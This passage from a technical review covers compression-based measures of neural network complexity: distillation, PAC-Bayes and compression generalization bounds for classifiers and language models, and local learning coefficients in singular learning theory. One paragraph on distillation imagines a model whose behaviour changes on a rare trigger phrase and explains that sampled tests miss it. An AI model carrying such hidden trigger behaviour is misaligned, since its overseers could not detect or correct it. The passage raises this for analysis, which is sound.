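where Pw supplies the entries of U and V. Because U and V multiply each other, the reachable networks now form a curved surface. The sender quantizes and encodes w as before. Only the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, and the final layer receive adapters. All other weights keep their random starting values.

The code is short, but the network it describes predicts text badly. Lotfi and colleagues used the architecture of GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights. Ordinary training reached a loss of 4.35 bits per token on new text, compared with 10.53 for SubLoRA, 11.21 for adapters alone and 13.85 for a random subspace alone. Guessing uniformly would give 15.62. These losses correspond to a perplexity of about 20 for the ordinary model and about 1,500 for the SubLoRA model. Much of the text the SubLoRA model generates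 is ungrammatical.

Lotfi and colleagues chose these models for their error bounds, and other settings gave lower losses. Still, the gap of about 4.3 in the usual units of loss is more than eight times the tolerance of 0.5 that Urdshals and colleagues allowed when they quantized Pythia. The size of the SubLoRA code is therefore not an upper bound on the bits needed to predict text as well as ordinary GPT-2 does.

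### Training a student to imitate a teacher

Distillation starts with a network that has fewer weights. For each position in a text, the original network, called the teacher, gives a probability to every possible next token. The smaller network, the student, learns to reproduce all these probabilities, which tell it more than the single token that actually comes next. If the teacher gives token a the probability p(a) and the student gives it q(a), training minimizes the sum of −p(a) log q(a) over all tokens. With the teacher fixed, this amounts to minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

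Σ p(a) log₂ (p(a) / q(a))

The divergence is the average number of extra bits per token needed to encode the teacher's choices with a code designed for the student's probabilities. If the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.04 bits. Many versions of distillation flatten or sharpen both sets of probabilities by an amount called the temperature before comparing them.

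A student's compressed size is an upper bound on the description length of the teacher's behaviour, to within the remaining divergence between the two. For example, if a student with one billion weights can be stored at 4 bits per weight without diverging further from the teacher on the test text, then 4 billion bits are enough to approximate the teacher that closely on that text. The bound is more informative about the teacher when the divergence is small.

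In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Samuel Stanton and colleagues found that student networks often fail to match their teachers closely, even when they have enough capacity to match them exactly. They traced much of the problem to the difficulty of the optimization. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues studied language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights and found that students diverged more from their teachers as the teachers became more capable. Past some point, a better teacher produced a student that was worse at predicting text. The researchers attribute this to a gap in learning capacity, which includes both the functions a network can represent and how well training can find them. A poor match therefore doesn't prove that the student was too small.

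Busbridge and colleagues fitted a law in which a student's loss on real text depends on the student's size, the amount of text used for distillation and the teacher's loss. The teacher's size mattered little apart from its effect on the teacher's loss, so a large teacher and a small one with the same loss should produce equally good students.

Some students predicted text better than their teachers. Their probabilities must differ from their teachers', so a low loss on real text is not evidence that a student is a faithful copy. Using a student's size to measure the teacher's behaviour therefore requires reporting the divergence between them. If the aim is only to predict text in few bits, a teacher is not essential. Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training up to a point, but cannot reach a lower loss once both have enough data or computing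 time.

### The task, the behaviour and the weights

A description of a network's exact weights also specifies its behaviour, and therefore a network that performs the task. An upper bound on the complexity of the weights is thus also an upper bound for the behaviour and the task, but the reverse does not hold.

Subspace training gives an upper bound on the description length needed for the task. It uses the original network only to set the target performance. Araya and colleagues point out that intrinsic dimension is a property of the whole set of solutions, so a single solution is not enough to infer it. Lotfi and colleagues' code exactly reproduces the weights of the network they trained in the subspace, but it does not bound the complexity of an ordinary network that performs the same task.

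Suppose two networks classify digits equally well, but one has also learned arbitrary labels for 3,000 images of random noise. With ten possible labels, any description that preserves the noise labels needs about 10,000 bits for them. The intrinsic dimension of digit classification is the same whichever network someone starts from. Quantizing the second network might preserve the noise labels, since the method stays near the original weights, but it could also lose them and still meet a tolerance measured only on digits. The bounds can also differ when neither network has learned anything extra, because training may have produced needlessly complicated weights for a function that a much smaller network computes on every input.

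Distillation comes closer to measuring behaviour, since the student learns from the teacher's outputs, but only on the inputs that someone supplies. If student and teacher choose the same label on all of 10,000 randomly drawn test inputs, one can be 95 per cent confident that they disagree on less than about 0.03 per cent of inputs from the same distribution. The test provides almost no evidence about inputs that such sampling rarely produces.

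A teacher might translate normally unless the prompt contains a certain rare ten-word phrase, in which case it refuses. If the phrase never occurs in the distillation text, learning this exception doesn't lower a student's loss. The exception takes bits to describe, so a search for the smallest student that passes the test will tend to leave it out. The resulting size may then be too small to describe the teacher's full behaviour, even if the student matches the teacher perfectly on the test inputs. Adding prompts with the phrase to the distillation text would solve the problem, but only someone who already suspected that the phrase mattered would know to add them.

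## Compressed size in generalization bounds

Training fits a network to its training examples, so a low error on those examples does not guarantee a low error on new ones. A generalization bound limits how much higher the expected error on new examples can be. It is computed from the training error and a measure of how closely training could have tailored the network to its examples, so it requires no held-out test data. Compressed size can serve as that measure because a short description can hold little information about the peculiarities of the training data.

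### From one fixed network to a trained one

Suppose someone chooses a network h before seeing any data and then tests it on m independent examples. Call its average loss on them R̂(h), and its expected loss on a new example from the same source R(h). If the loss always falls within a range of width Δ, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the test flatters the network by t or more:

Pr[R(h) ≥ R̂(h) + t] ≤ exp(−2mt²/Δ²)

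For error rates, each example counts as 0 or 1, so Δ is 1. With 60,000 examples (the size of the MNIST training set) and a 5 per cent chance of failure, t is half a percentage point.

A trained network breaks the first condition. Training saw the examples and picked from a vast number of candidates, some of which fit those examples by luck. The proof that Lotfi and colleagues give in their paper on the first bounds for language models therefore covers every candidate at once. Before seeing the data, one divides a total failure probability δ among the candidates, giving each h a share P(h), with shares that add up to at most 1. Setting the right-hand side of Hoeffding's inequality equal to P(h)δ and solving for t gives each candidate its own margin. The chance that any margin fails is at most the sum of all the P(h)δ, which is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate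 satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ√((log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2m)

and that includes the one training selects. (The logarithms are natural ones.) The number of networks that the architecture can represent does not appear in the formula. Only the share of the selected network matters.

Theorists call P(h) a prior, but the proof uses it only to divide up δ. Nothing here assumes that simple networks are more likely to be right, and a badly chosen prior makes the bound loose, not false. Compressed size enters through the simplicity prior, P(h) = 2^−K(h)/Z, which gives larger shares to networks with shorter descriptions. The compressed size C, in bits, bounds K(h) from above:

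log 1/P(h) ≤ C log 2 + 2 log C

The last term pays for marking where the message ends.

For a network that compresses to 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte, and was trained on 60,000 examples, the penalty is about 21.5 percentage points. The penalty grows with the square root of the compressed size, so a network a quarter of the size, at 2,000 bits, still has half the penalty, about 10.8 points. The penalty reaches 100 points at about 2.9 bits per training example, or 22 kilobytes for MNIST. The fully connected MNIST network in Li and colleagues' experiments takes up 800 kilobytes uncompressed, so the bound is useless for it without compression.

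### Bits back from robustness

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") apply to a network drawn at random from a distribution Q, such as the trained weights plus a little noise. David McAllester's version for error rates replaces log 1/P(h) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and the prior:

E[R(h)] ≤ E[R̂(h)] + √((KL(Q‖P) + log(m/δ) + 2) / (2m − 1))

where the averages are over networks drawn from Q. If Q contains only one network, the divergence is just log 1/P(h).

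In their 2022 paper on image classifiers, Lotfi and colleagues explain the divergence as a saving in bits. If many nearby networks are equally good, the sender can transmit any of them. The sender can let a second message determine the choice, and so recover some of the bits used to describe the weights. A network that still works well when noise is added to its weights therefore has a smaller penalty than one calculated from the size of its compressed file alone.

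### The first compression bounds

A bound is non-vacuous if it guarantees better performance than random guessing. For years, almost no bounds for realistic networks met this standard. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained the first non-vacuous bound for a deep network, which guaranteed an error of at most 16.1 per cent on a two-class version of MNIST, but they retrained the network to minimize the bound.

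*Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (Arora et al., 2018) measures how much noise inside a trained network changes its output. It shows that a network whose output changes little can be approximated by a simpler one with fewer effective parameters. According to the survey *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018), the simpler network's score for each class may differ from the original's by at most a fixed margin γ. The approach was influential, but *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch et al., 2018) reports that its bounds were still vacuous for MNIST and for ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

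Zhou and colleagues took the more direct approach of applying engineers' compression methods and measuring the compressed size. They pruned all but 1.5 per cent of the weights of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network for MNIST, and stored the remaining weights with a 4-bit codebook. This reduced the file from 168.4 to 8.1 kibibytes. The network also tolerated random noise in its remaining weights, which reduced the effective size by another 1.88 kibibytes, to 6.23. The resulting bound was an error of at most 46 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for random guessing among the ten digits.

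"Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale" compressed an ImageNet classifier designed for mobile phones to an effective size of 350 kibibytes. This gave an upper bound of 96.5 per cent on the network's error rate, compared with 99.9 per cent for random guessing. The compressed network, with noise added to its weights, misclassified only 35 per cent of the training images, so about 60 points of the bound came from the penalty for compressed size.

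### Tighter bounds for image classifiers

In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues reduced the MNIST bound to 11.6 per cent by using the shorter codes that random subspaces allow, for a network compressed to 0.38 kilobytes. They also used a PAC-Bayes formula due to Olivier Catoni, which is tighter than the basic formula. At that size, the basic formula's penalty alone would be about 13 points, more than their whole bound. The table shows their bounds on error, in per cent. Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

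| Dataset | Guessing | Random starting weights | Pre-trained on another dataset | Pre-trained on part of the same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90 | 11.6 | 9.0 | 1.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90 | 32.8 | 28.2 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 58.2 | 35.1 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99 | 94.6 | 81.3 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet | 99.9 | 93.5 | – | 40.9 |

The fourth column shows the effect of transfer learning, in which a network learns one task before training on another. The prior now favours networks that are easy to describe to a receiver who already has the pre-trained weights. Starting from weights trained on ImageNet reduced the bound for CIFAR-10 from 58.2 to 35.1 per cent. The bound is valid because the CIFAR-10 images were not used to choose the prior. It covers only what the network learned from CIFAR-10 and does not limit the complexity of the pre-trained network.

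The bounds in the last column are the tightest but explain the least. The researchers split the training set, used one part to train the starting weights, and calculated the bound from the other part. This approach is called using a data-dependent prior. Lotfi and colleagues found that very small subspace dimensions gave the lowest bounds, so nearly all the learning had already happened on the first part. The second part then served as an ordinary test set. With 10,000 examples in it, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 1.2 percentage points for a network of any size, even one that has memorized the first part. Such a bound shows that the starting network already did well on unseen data, but doesn't explain why. Lotfi and colleagues add that data-independent bounds correspond to a lossless compression of the training data, as in a two-part code, whereas data-dependent ones do not.

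Lotfi and colleagues also used data-independent bounds to test explanations of why networks generalize. One hypothesis is that they generalize because of the randomness in standard training, which adjusts the weights using a few examples at a time. Training on all the examples at once gave almost the same bounds on error: 11.2 per cent instead of 11.55 on MNIST, and 75.3 instead of 74.68 with a larger network on CIFAR-10. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that the randomness isn't needed to explain good generalization. The bounds make this conclusion reasonable, but two networks with the same bound can still have different errors.

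### Whole documents as examples

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent examples and a bounded loss. Language modeling meets neither condition, because each token depends on the ones before it and the loss −log₂ p grows without limit as the probability p the model assigns to the correct token approaches zero.

In the first bounds for language models, Lotfi and colleagues avoided the dependence by treating each document as one example and averaging the loss over its tokens. To limit the loss, they used prediction smoothing, which mixes the model's probabilities with a uniform guess over the vocabulary of V tokens:

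p(token) = (1 − α) · p_model(token) + α/V

Now no token has a probability below α/V, and the loss stays within a range of width

Δ = log₂(1 + (1 − α)V/α)

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. With α = 0.1, the range Δ is about 18.8 bits, and smoothing raises the loss on any token by at most 0.15 bits. Reducing α to 0.01 limits this increase to 0.015 bits but widens Δ to 22.2 bits. Lotfi and colleagues chose the α that gave each model the lowest bound and included the bits needed to specify α in the model's description.

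Calculating the training loss over nine billion tokens would take three days on eight graphics processors, so they estimated it from 10,000 randomly chosen documents, which took 45 minutes on one. They added a second margin for the sampling error. At Δ = 18.8 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, that margin is about 0.23 bits per token.

SubLoRA, which places low-rank adapters in a random subspace, gave the best bound for the GPT-2 small architecture, 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. Adapters alone gave 13.09 and a subspace alone gave 14.59. The bound for the ordinary trained network was 70.76, far worse than guessing. The guarantee on SubLoRA's error rate is weak, since it says only that the model's most probable token is wrong at most 96.41 per cent of the time.

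Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) report in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* that modern language models have hundreds of weights per training document. They observe that a generalization bound based on the number of documents therefore requires compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which severely harms its performance.

If a model is already pre-trained, what it learns from a further task can be described in far fewer bits. Lotfi and colleagues used SubLoRA to fine-tune GPT-2 on two tasks, judging whether two questions have the same meaning and whether a sentence is grammatical. The bounds on error were 35.27 and 38.89 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When training started from random weights, the bounds were 71.72 and 53.42 per cent, which are vacuous because they are worse than guessing.

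### Single tokens as examples

A training set contains far more tokens than documents, so a bound that counted tokens could allow a much larger model. Lotfi and colleagues derived one in a second 2024 paper by comparing the loss on each token with its expected value given the preceding text. This difference averages zero whatever that text is, so its running total is a martingale. Azuma's inequality limits how far a martingale is likely to drift, just as Hoeffding's does for the total over independent examples. The rest of the proof and the form of the bound are unchanged, except that m is now the number of tokens. Each token can also have its own α, chosen by an extra output of the network, and Δ becomes the root mean square of the separate ranges.

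With nine billion tokens of web text, extreme compression was no longer worthwhile. SubLoRA gave a bound of 10.49 bits per token for GPT-2 small, while quantizing the publicly released model gave 7.61. Unlike the SubLoRA model, the quantized model writes coherent sentences.

For larger models, Lotfi and colleagues took Llama 2 networks that QuIP# had quantized, compressed the files with gzip to measure their size, and evaluated them on Amber, a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens. Guessing gives 14.97 bits per token. The bounds were:

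| Model | 2 bits per weight | 3 bits per weight | 4 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.28 | 4.35 | 4.49 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.52 | 4.76 | 4.96 |
| Llama 2 70B | 6.14 | 6.77 | 7.33 |

The paper's shorter table gives a bound of 4.51 for the 13B model at 2 bits, which differs from the full results only by rounding, and 6.39 for the 70B model. The 6.39 is probably a mistake, because the error rates beside it match those of the 70B chat model, which has a bound of 6.40 in the full results.

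For the 7B model, 7 billion weights at 2 bits each take 14 billion bits, so log 1/P(h) is about 9.7 billion. Dividing by twice 1.2 trillion and taking the square root gives about 0.064. If Δ is 18, roughly what α = 0.11 gives for Llama's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the penalty is about 1.15 bits per token. This leaves about 3.1 bits of the 4.28 for the training loss and the smaller terms. For the 70B model, the penalty is √10 times larger, about 3.6 bits, and the other terms make up about 2.5 bits of its bound. The larger model predicts the text better, but the increase in the penalty is larger than the improvement.

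A bound of several bits per token might reflect only word frequencies and common word pairs. To check this, Lotfi and colleagues calculated bounds for Markov chains, which predict the next token from a table of what followed the last k tokens in the training text. The best Markov chain, with k = 1, had a bound of 10.5 bits. With k = 4, the table was so large that the bound rose to 22.4. A quantized GPT-2 given only the four previous tokens had a bound of 7.9, which fell to 7.6 with 1,024 tokens. GPT-2's guaranteed performance is therefore better than simple counts can provide, though nearly all of the guaranteed improvement comes from the last four tokens.

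### When the data grow with the model

Azuma's inequality allows for the possibility that every token's loss swings across the whole range Δ. In practice most losses vary much less. Finzi and colleagues proved an inequality that measures this variation on the training data itself. Let c be the compressed size per training token, in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). For N weights at b bits each and D tokens, c is roughly (N/D) · b · log 2. With V again the size of the vocabulary, their bound on the expected loss of the smoothed, quantized model is

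R̂(h) + c log V + Σ√c + √(2c) + quantization gap

where R̂(h) is the original model's training loss, Σ measures the variation in the loss, √(2c) is the cost of smoothing, and the quantization gap is the rise in training loss caused by rounding. The main term is now proportional to c instead of its square root, so halving the compressed size halves that term.

The models are trained at the compute-optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per weight. At 3 bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000, c is about 1/9. The four terms after R̂(h) are then roughly 1.2, 0.03, 0.47 and 0.1, which add up to about 1.8 nats per token. For comparison, the training loss is around 2 nats, and guessing would give a loss of about 11 nats. In the earlier formula, the penalty alone would be over 2.5 nats.

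The gain is greater for models trained on more data. For Llama 2 7B at 2 bits per parameter, with 1.2 trillion tokens, the c log V and smoothing terms total about 0.3 bits per token, compared with 1.15 from Azuma's inequality.

Finzi and colleagues tested the bound on Pythia models, using checkpoints close to the 20-token ratio and 4-bit GPTQ quantization. They left out the largest model, which has 12 billion weights, because it failed to quantize properly. The bound improved with model size, as the training loss did. The variation in the loss and the quantization gap both shrank as the models grew, but each contributed only a fraction of a nat. The two largest terms, c log V and the smoothing cost, stayed constant because the number of bits per weight was fixed. So the evidence that larger models have smaller penalties is sound, but it covers only a small part of the total penalty. Finzi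 and colleagues also estimated the models' information content from the training run instead of the file size. The resulting bounds for Pythia were looser but improved faster with scale.

### Which network the guarantee covers

All these numerical bounds apply to the compressed network, but people usually want to know about the original. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) gives a general framework that extends Arora and colleagues' bounds to the uncompressed network, though this extension does not by itself make those bounds non-vacuous.

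For classifiers, a bound on the compressed network's error can also be used to bound the original's. Whenever the original errs, either the compressed network errs too or the two disagree, so the original's error is at most the compressed network's error plus their rate of disagreement. Estimating that rate requires only new, unlabelled inputs. If the compressed network's bound is 11.6 per cent and the two disagree on 2 per cent of inputs, the original's error is at most 13.6 per cent, apart from sampling error. This bound is not useful if the two networks behave very differently, as the SubLoRA model and ordinary GPT-2 do. The distinction between the two networks matters less with 3- or 4-bit quantization, because the compressed model is close to the original and is often the one that people run.

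### Familiar contexts and new ones

Token-level bounds limit a model's expected loss only when the next token is redrawn after a passage from the training set. A model could therefore satisfy such a bound by predicting well after those passages, even if it predicted badly after all others.

Lotfi and colleagues reply that many different tokens can follow the same passage, especially at the start of a sentence, so memorizing the one that did isn't enough. They also estimated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found a correlation of 97.9 per cent with accuracy on other tasks. This is weak support, since the comparison covers only four models and larger models tend to do better on every measure. The small size of the code is a stronger reason to expect good predictions in new contexts. The 2-bit Llama 2 7B has about 0.012 bits per Amber token, far too few to store a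 separate rule for each passage. This argument is informal, and the theorem itself does not extend to new passages.

For some uses, familiar contexts matter most. Biologists designing antibodies, for example, often start from a known sequence and use a model to choose which changes to make. For models of antibody sequences, Lotfi and colleagues obtained bounds as low as 1.62 bits per token, compared with 4.86 for random guessing. Document-level bounds cover entirely new text, but so far only for models that generate poor text.

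### Better models with worse bounds

Llama 2 70B predicts text better than the 7B version but has a worse generalization bound. The three GPT-2 models that Lotfi and colleagues quantized show the same pattern, with bounds of 7.61, 8.50 and 10.47 bits as the number of weights rises from 124 to 774 million. This ordering seems to conflict with the idea that compressed size explains generalization.

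This is partly because quantization uses a similar number of bits for every weight, whether or not the extra weights add any complexity. SubLoRA does not, and with it Lotfi and colleagues found slightly better bounds for larger models: 12.12 bits at 124 million weights, 11.95 at 458 million and 12.01 at 849 million. The differences are small, and the bound on the most probable token's error did not improve consistently. They tuned the smallest model most thoroughly, so the bounds for the larger ones could probably be improved.

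The comparison also holds the data fixed while the model grows. When Finzi and colleagues increased the data in step with model size, the bound improved. A worse bound can therefore come from a wasteful code or too little data for the model's size, so it is poor evidence of worse generalization, though neither point shows that the 70B model is simpler than the 7B one.

### The gap between non-vacuous and tight

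Testing a classifier on 10,000 held-out images measures its error to within about 1.2 percentage points. No compression bound on CIFAR-10 with random starting weights comes close to that precision. Zhou and colleagues call their own bounds far from tight. They estimate that a sharp bound for an ImageNet network with 90 per cent training accuracy and 70 per cent test accuracy would require an effective size of about 30 kibibytes. Lotfi and colleagues later compressed an ImageNet network to 46.3 kilobytes, but their bound on its error was still 93.5 per cent.

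Loose bounds can be defended on the grounds that they help explain why networks generalize, which a test set does not. Zhou and colleagues say the purpose of such bounds is to give qualitative evidence that some property of networks matters for generalization. A non-vacuous bound proves that the property is sufficient for some generalization, which a correlation cannot do. But when the bound on error is 94.6 per cent and guessing gives 99, compressibility accounts for only a small part of the network's performance. The rest may come from structure that the code did not capture or from something other than compressibility.

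### Good generalization without a short code

A two-sided uniform convergence bound guarantees that training error and expected error stay close for every network in some set at once. In *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning* (2019), Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter constructed learning problems in which training finds classifiers with very low expected error, yet any such bound is nearly vacuous, even if the set contains only the classifiers that training actually produces. For each training set in these problems, there is an equally likely one that the classifier learned from the first gets almost entirely wrong.

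Compression bounds also cover all candidate classifiers at once, with a separate margin for each. Hoeffding's inequality limits deviations in both directions, so a classifier with a short code would need an error close to its expected error on almost every dataset of that size. The classifiers in Nagarajan and Kolter's examples don't meet this condition, so they cannot have short codes. A compressed version could still have a short code if compression removed whatever causes the errors on the counterpart dataset, but the bound would then apply to the compressed version rather than the original.

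This is consistent with the compression results. Lotfi and colleagues claim that compressibility implies generalization, but they do not claim the reverse. Zhou and colleagues prove that a training procedure that tends to overfit must produce networks that are, on average, hard to compress, because the networks have to contain information about which examples were in the training set. Neither result rules out a network that generalizes well and is hard to compress.

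### A short enough code

The size in each of these bounds is the length of a code that someone has found. The bound of 4.28 bits per token for Llama 2 7B means that about 14 billion bits are few enough, given 1.2 trillion tokens, to guarantee far better predictions than guessing. The network's shortest description could be a thousand times smaller and this bound would still hold, though finding that description would lower the bound. A vacuous bound is just as uninformative about the shortest description. Quantized GPT-2 small, trained without adapters or a subspace, had a bound of 70.76 when each document counted as one example and 7.61 when each token did. The difference comes mainly from the number of examples, not from a shorter code, so a vacuous bound may mean only that there were too few examples for a code of that length.

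## Why some trained weights need little precision

A network may tolerate some rounding regardless of the compression method, because many settings of its weights work equally well. Urdshals and colleagues use this fact to extend the MDL principle to neural networks. If any value within a certain sixteenth of a weight's range works equally well, four bits are enough to specify the weight, because they can identify that sixteenth.

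### The volume of good weights

Each setting of a network's d weights is a point in d-dimensional space. Around the trained point w*, let V(ε) be the volume of the region where the loss is at most ε above its value at w*. As Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, picking out this region within a neighbourhood of volume V₀ takes

log₂(V₀ / V(ε))

bits. The larger the region, the fewer bits it takes, as with noise-tolerant networks in PAC-Bayes bounds.

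Suppose the loss rises with the square of the distance from w* in every direction. A tolerance of ε then lets each weight move by an amount proportional to √ε, so the volume of the region within tolerance is proportional to ε^(d/2), where d is the number of weights. Halving the tolerance therefore adds half a bit per weight to the description length. Curvature changes only the constant multiplying ε^(d/2). If the loss curves four times as sharply in one direction, the weights can move only half as far in that direction, which adds one bit to the description length at any tolerance.

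Classical statistics assumes a regular model, in which different weights always give different predictions and the loss curves upwards in every direction around the best fit. For small ε, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of a minimum then scales as ε^(d/2), where d is the number of weights. The exponent is the same for every minimum, so only curvature can distinguish one from another. Neural networks break both conditions. For example, if all of a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. The loss is flat in those directions, so the classical formula for the volume fails because it divides by the square root of the product of the curvatures, which is zero.

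Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe built on results from algebraic geometry, covers such cases. For small ε it gives

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant, λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC) and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. When m is 1, each halving of the tolerance costs λ bits for the network as a whole. The LLC is d/2 in a regular model and usually lower in a singular one, where it depends on the data and can differ from one minimum to another.

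The table works this out for four simple losses with two weights, both between −1 and 1.

| Loss | LLC | Bits at ε = 2⁻²⁰ | Bits at ε = 2⁻⁴⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 20.3 | 40.3 |
| 16w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 22.3 | 42.3 |
| w₁² | 1/2 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1/4 | 4.0 | 9.0 |

Increasing the curvature in one direction sixteenfold adds two bits at either tolerance, while a lower LLC saves more bits as the tolerance shrinks. Lau and colleagues also prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates, whereas rescaling the weights can change a curvature-based measure of flatness even if the function stays the same.

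### From volume to a two-part code

Urdshals and colleagues use the volume law to build a code. The sender and receiver, who both know the architecture, agree on a finite list of probability distributions, spaced so that every distribution the network can represent lies within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of ε from one on the list. Each listed distribution gets a probability roughly equal to the share of weight space whose distributions lie within ε of it. Its code length is minus the logarithm of that probability, so a distribution that many weight settings produce has a short code.

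The sender fits the network to the data, names the listed distribution closest to the fit, and uses that distribution to encode the data. The redundancy is the number of extra bits this takes compared with a sender who knows the true distribution. With a finer list, the data takes fewer bits to encode but the distribution takes more bits to name. With n data points, the best ε is proportional to 1/n. Chance variation in the data puts the fitted distribution about 1/n from the truth, so the extra precision of a finer list would only record noise. A list g times coarser would shorten the name by a number of bits proportional to log g but could lengthen the encoded data by a number proportional to g.

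Substituting this ε into the volume law gives the theorem. The redundancy is

R_n = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

where the last term stays bounded as n grows. Take a network with a million weights and 2²⁰ (about a million) data points. The leading term is 10 million bits if λ = d/2, and one million if λ = d/20.

To leading order, the total code length for a minimum is its loss times n plus its LLC times log n. More data can therefore favour a more complex solution. Suppose one minimum has a loss of 2.00 and an LLC of 100, and another has a loss of 1.99 and an LLC of 10,000. The simpler solution gives the shorter code up to about 16 million data points, and the more complex one does after that. The theory of such switches is mature for Bayesian learning, but for ordinary training the evidence is experimental.

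The theorem assumes independent data points and a network that can represent their true distribution exactly. Text does not meet these conditions. Urdshals and colleagues suggest treating each passage that fills the model's context window as one independent data point, but they still call the assumption a severe weakness for applications to language. The theorem is also asymptotic, and the bounded term that it treats as a constant need not be small. In the regular network above, the leading term is 10 bits per weight. Quadrupling the curvature in every direction would add another bit per weight, all of it in this constant term.

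### Bits per weight

Quantization does not use a list of distributions. To connect it with the theory, Urdshals and colleagues give a less formal argument. Rounding to a grid with spacing s confines the weights to a cell whose volume is proportional to s^d. The loss stays within the tolerance if the whole cell around w* fits inside the region of good weights. They replace this requirement with a weaker one, that the cell's volume should not exceed the region's. Leaving out constants and the logarithmic factor, this means s^d ≤ ε^λ. A grid with spacing s has about 1/s levels, so the number of bits per weight at the limit is

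b* ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

For a tolerance of 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001, this gives 5 bits per weight if λ = d/2 and half a bit if λ = d/20. An average of half a bit per weight requires an entropy coder or a code that covers many weights at once.

The argument leaves out how the bits are divided among the weights. For the loss w₁² in the table, at a tolerance of 2⁻²⁰, the formula gives five bits for each of the two weights. The total is right, but w₁ needs all ten bits and w₂ needs none. A grid with five bits for each weight can move w₁ by 1/32, which raises the loss to about a thousand times the tolerance. A common grid fine enough for w₁ would waste ten bits on w₂. The formula therefore describes a code that gives each direction the precision it needs, and ordinary quantization may take many more bits.

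### Estimating the LLC

Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in a space with billions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by sampling weights near w* and recording how much worse they are. They draw each setting w with a probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

where L(w) is the average loss on n data points. A larger β favours weights with a lower loss, and a larger γ keeps the samples closer to w*. The estimate is

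λ̂ = nβ · (average L(w) − L(w*))

In a quadratic bowl, each direction adds 1/(2nβ) to the average loss when γ is small, so the estimate is close to the correct value, d/2. A direction that does not affect the loss adds nothing. The program draws the samples using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes ordinary training steps, pulls the weights back towards w* and adds random noise.

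The best evidence for the estimator comes from deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply their inputs by matrices. Mathematicians have worked out the exact LLC of these networks, and Lau and colleagues obtained accurate estimates for sizes up to 100 million weights. For ResNet-18, an image classifier, they had no true values and could only compare estimates with each other. Training with a higher learning rate, smaller batches or more momentum gave lower LLCs and better test accuracy, as they expected of a measure of complexity.

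No theorem yet explains why the sampling works. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local* that existing guarantees for SGLD assume limits on how fast the gradient grows, and that deep linear networks with more than one layer violate these limits. They tested five samplers against exact LLCs, and the most accurate was a version of SGLD that adapts the step size for each weight. Urdshals and colleagues used a sampler of this kind.

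The settings still need careful tuning. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) used step sizes that differed by a factor of 300 across five experiments to keep its estimates numerically stable. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) calibrated its settings on single attention heads and scaled them by hand for larger parts of the network. The settings would be easier to check if more exact learning coefficients were known. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) calculates them for models with two parameters, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds for small architectures, but neither provides a true value for a language model.

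### The Pythia experiment

Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, using checkpoints from training steps 2,000 to 90,000. At each checkpoint, they compared the critical number of levels (the number in the coarsest grid within their tolerance of 0.5) with a separate estimate of the LLC. Each LLC estimate for the largest model took about three and a half hours on one high-end graphics processor.

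Checkpoints with a higher estimated LLC needed more levels. Within each model, a straight line fitted a range of checkpoints with an R² of about 0.98 or more, where 1 is a perfect fit. Other tolerances gave similar curves. The fit was worse when the researchers used the largest weight as the limit of the grid instead of searching for the best range.

Results for other kinds of compression and damage were less regular:

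- **Factorization:** They replaced matrices in selected layers with products of thinner ones. The share of parameters that a model had to keep mostly rose with the LLC, but it levelled off late in training for the 6.9-billion-weight model.
- **Noise:** Checkpoints with a higher LLC mostly tolerated less noise when its strength was proportional to each weight. With equally strong noise on every weight the pattern was more complicated, probably because the size of the weights changed during training.
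- **Pruning:** They deleted attention heads at random and retrained for 1,000 steps. The resulting loss curves were so uneven that they did not compare them with the LLC.

### Levels, bits and missing checkpoints

Under the formula, the number of bits per weight should rise linearly with the LLC, so the number of levels should rise exponentially. The introduction describes the linear relationship in terms of bits, but the paper's graphs and fits use the number of levels, and the text presents the straight lines as the formula's prediction.

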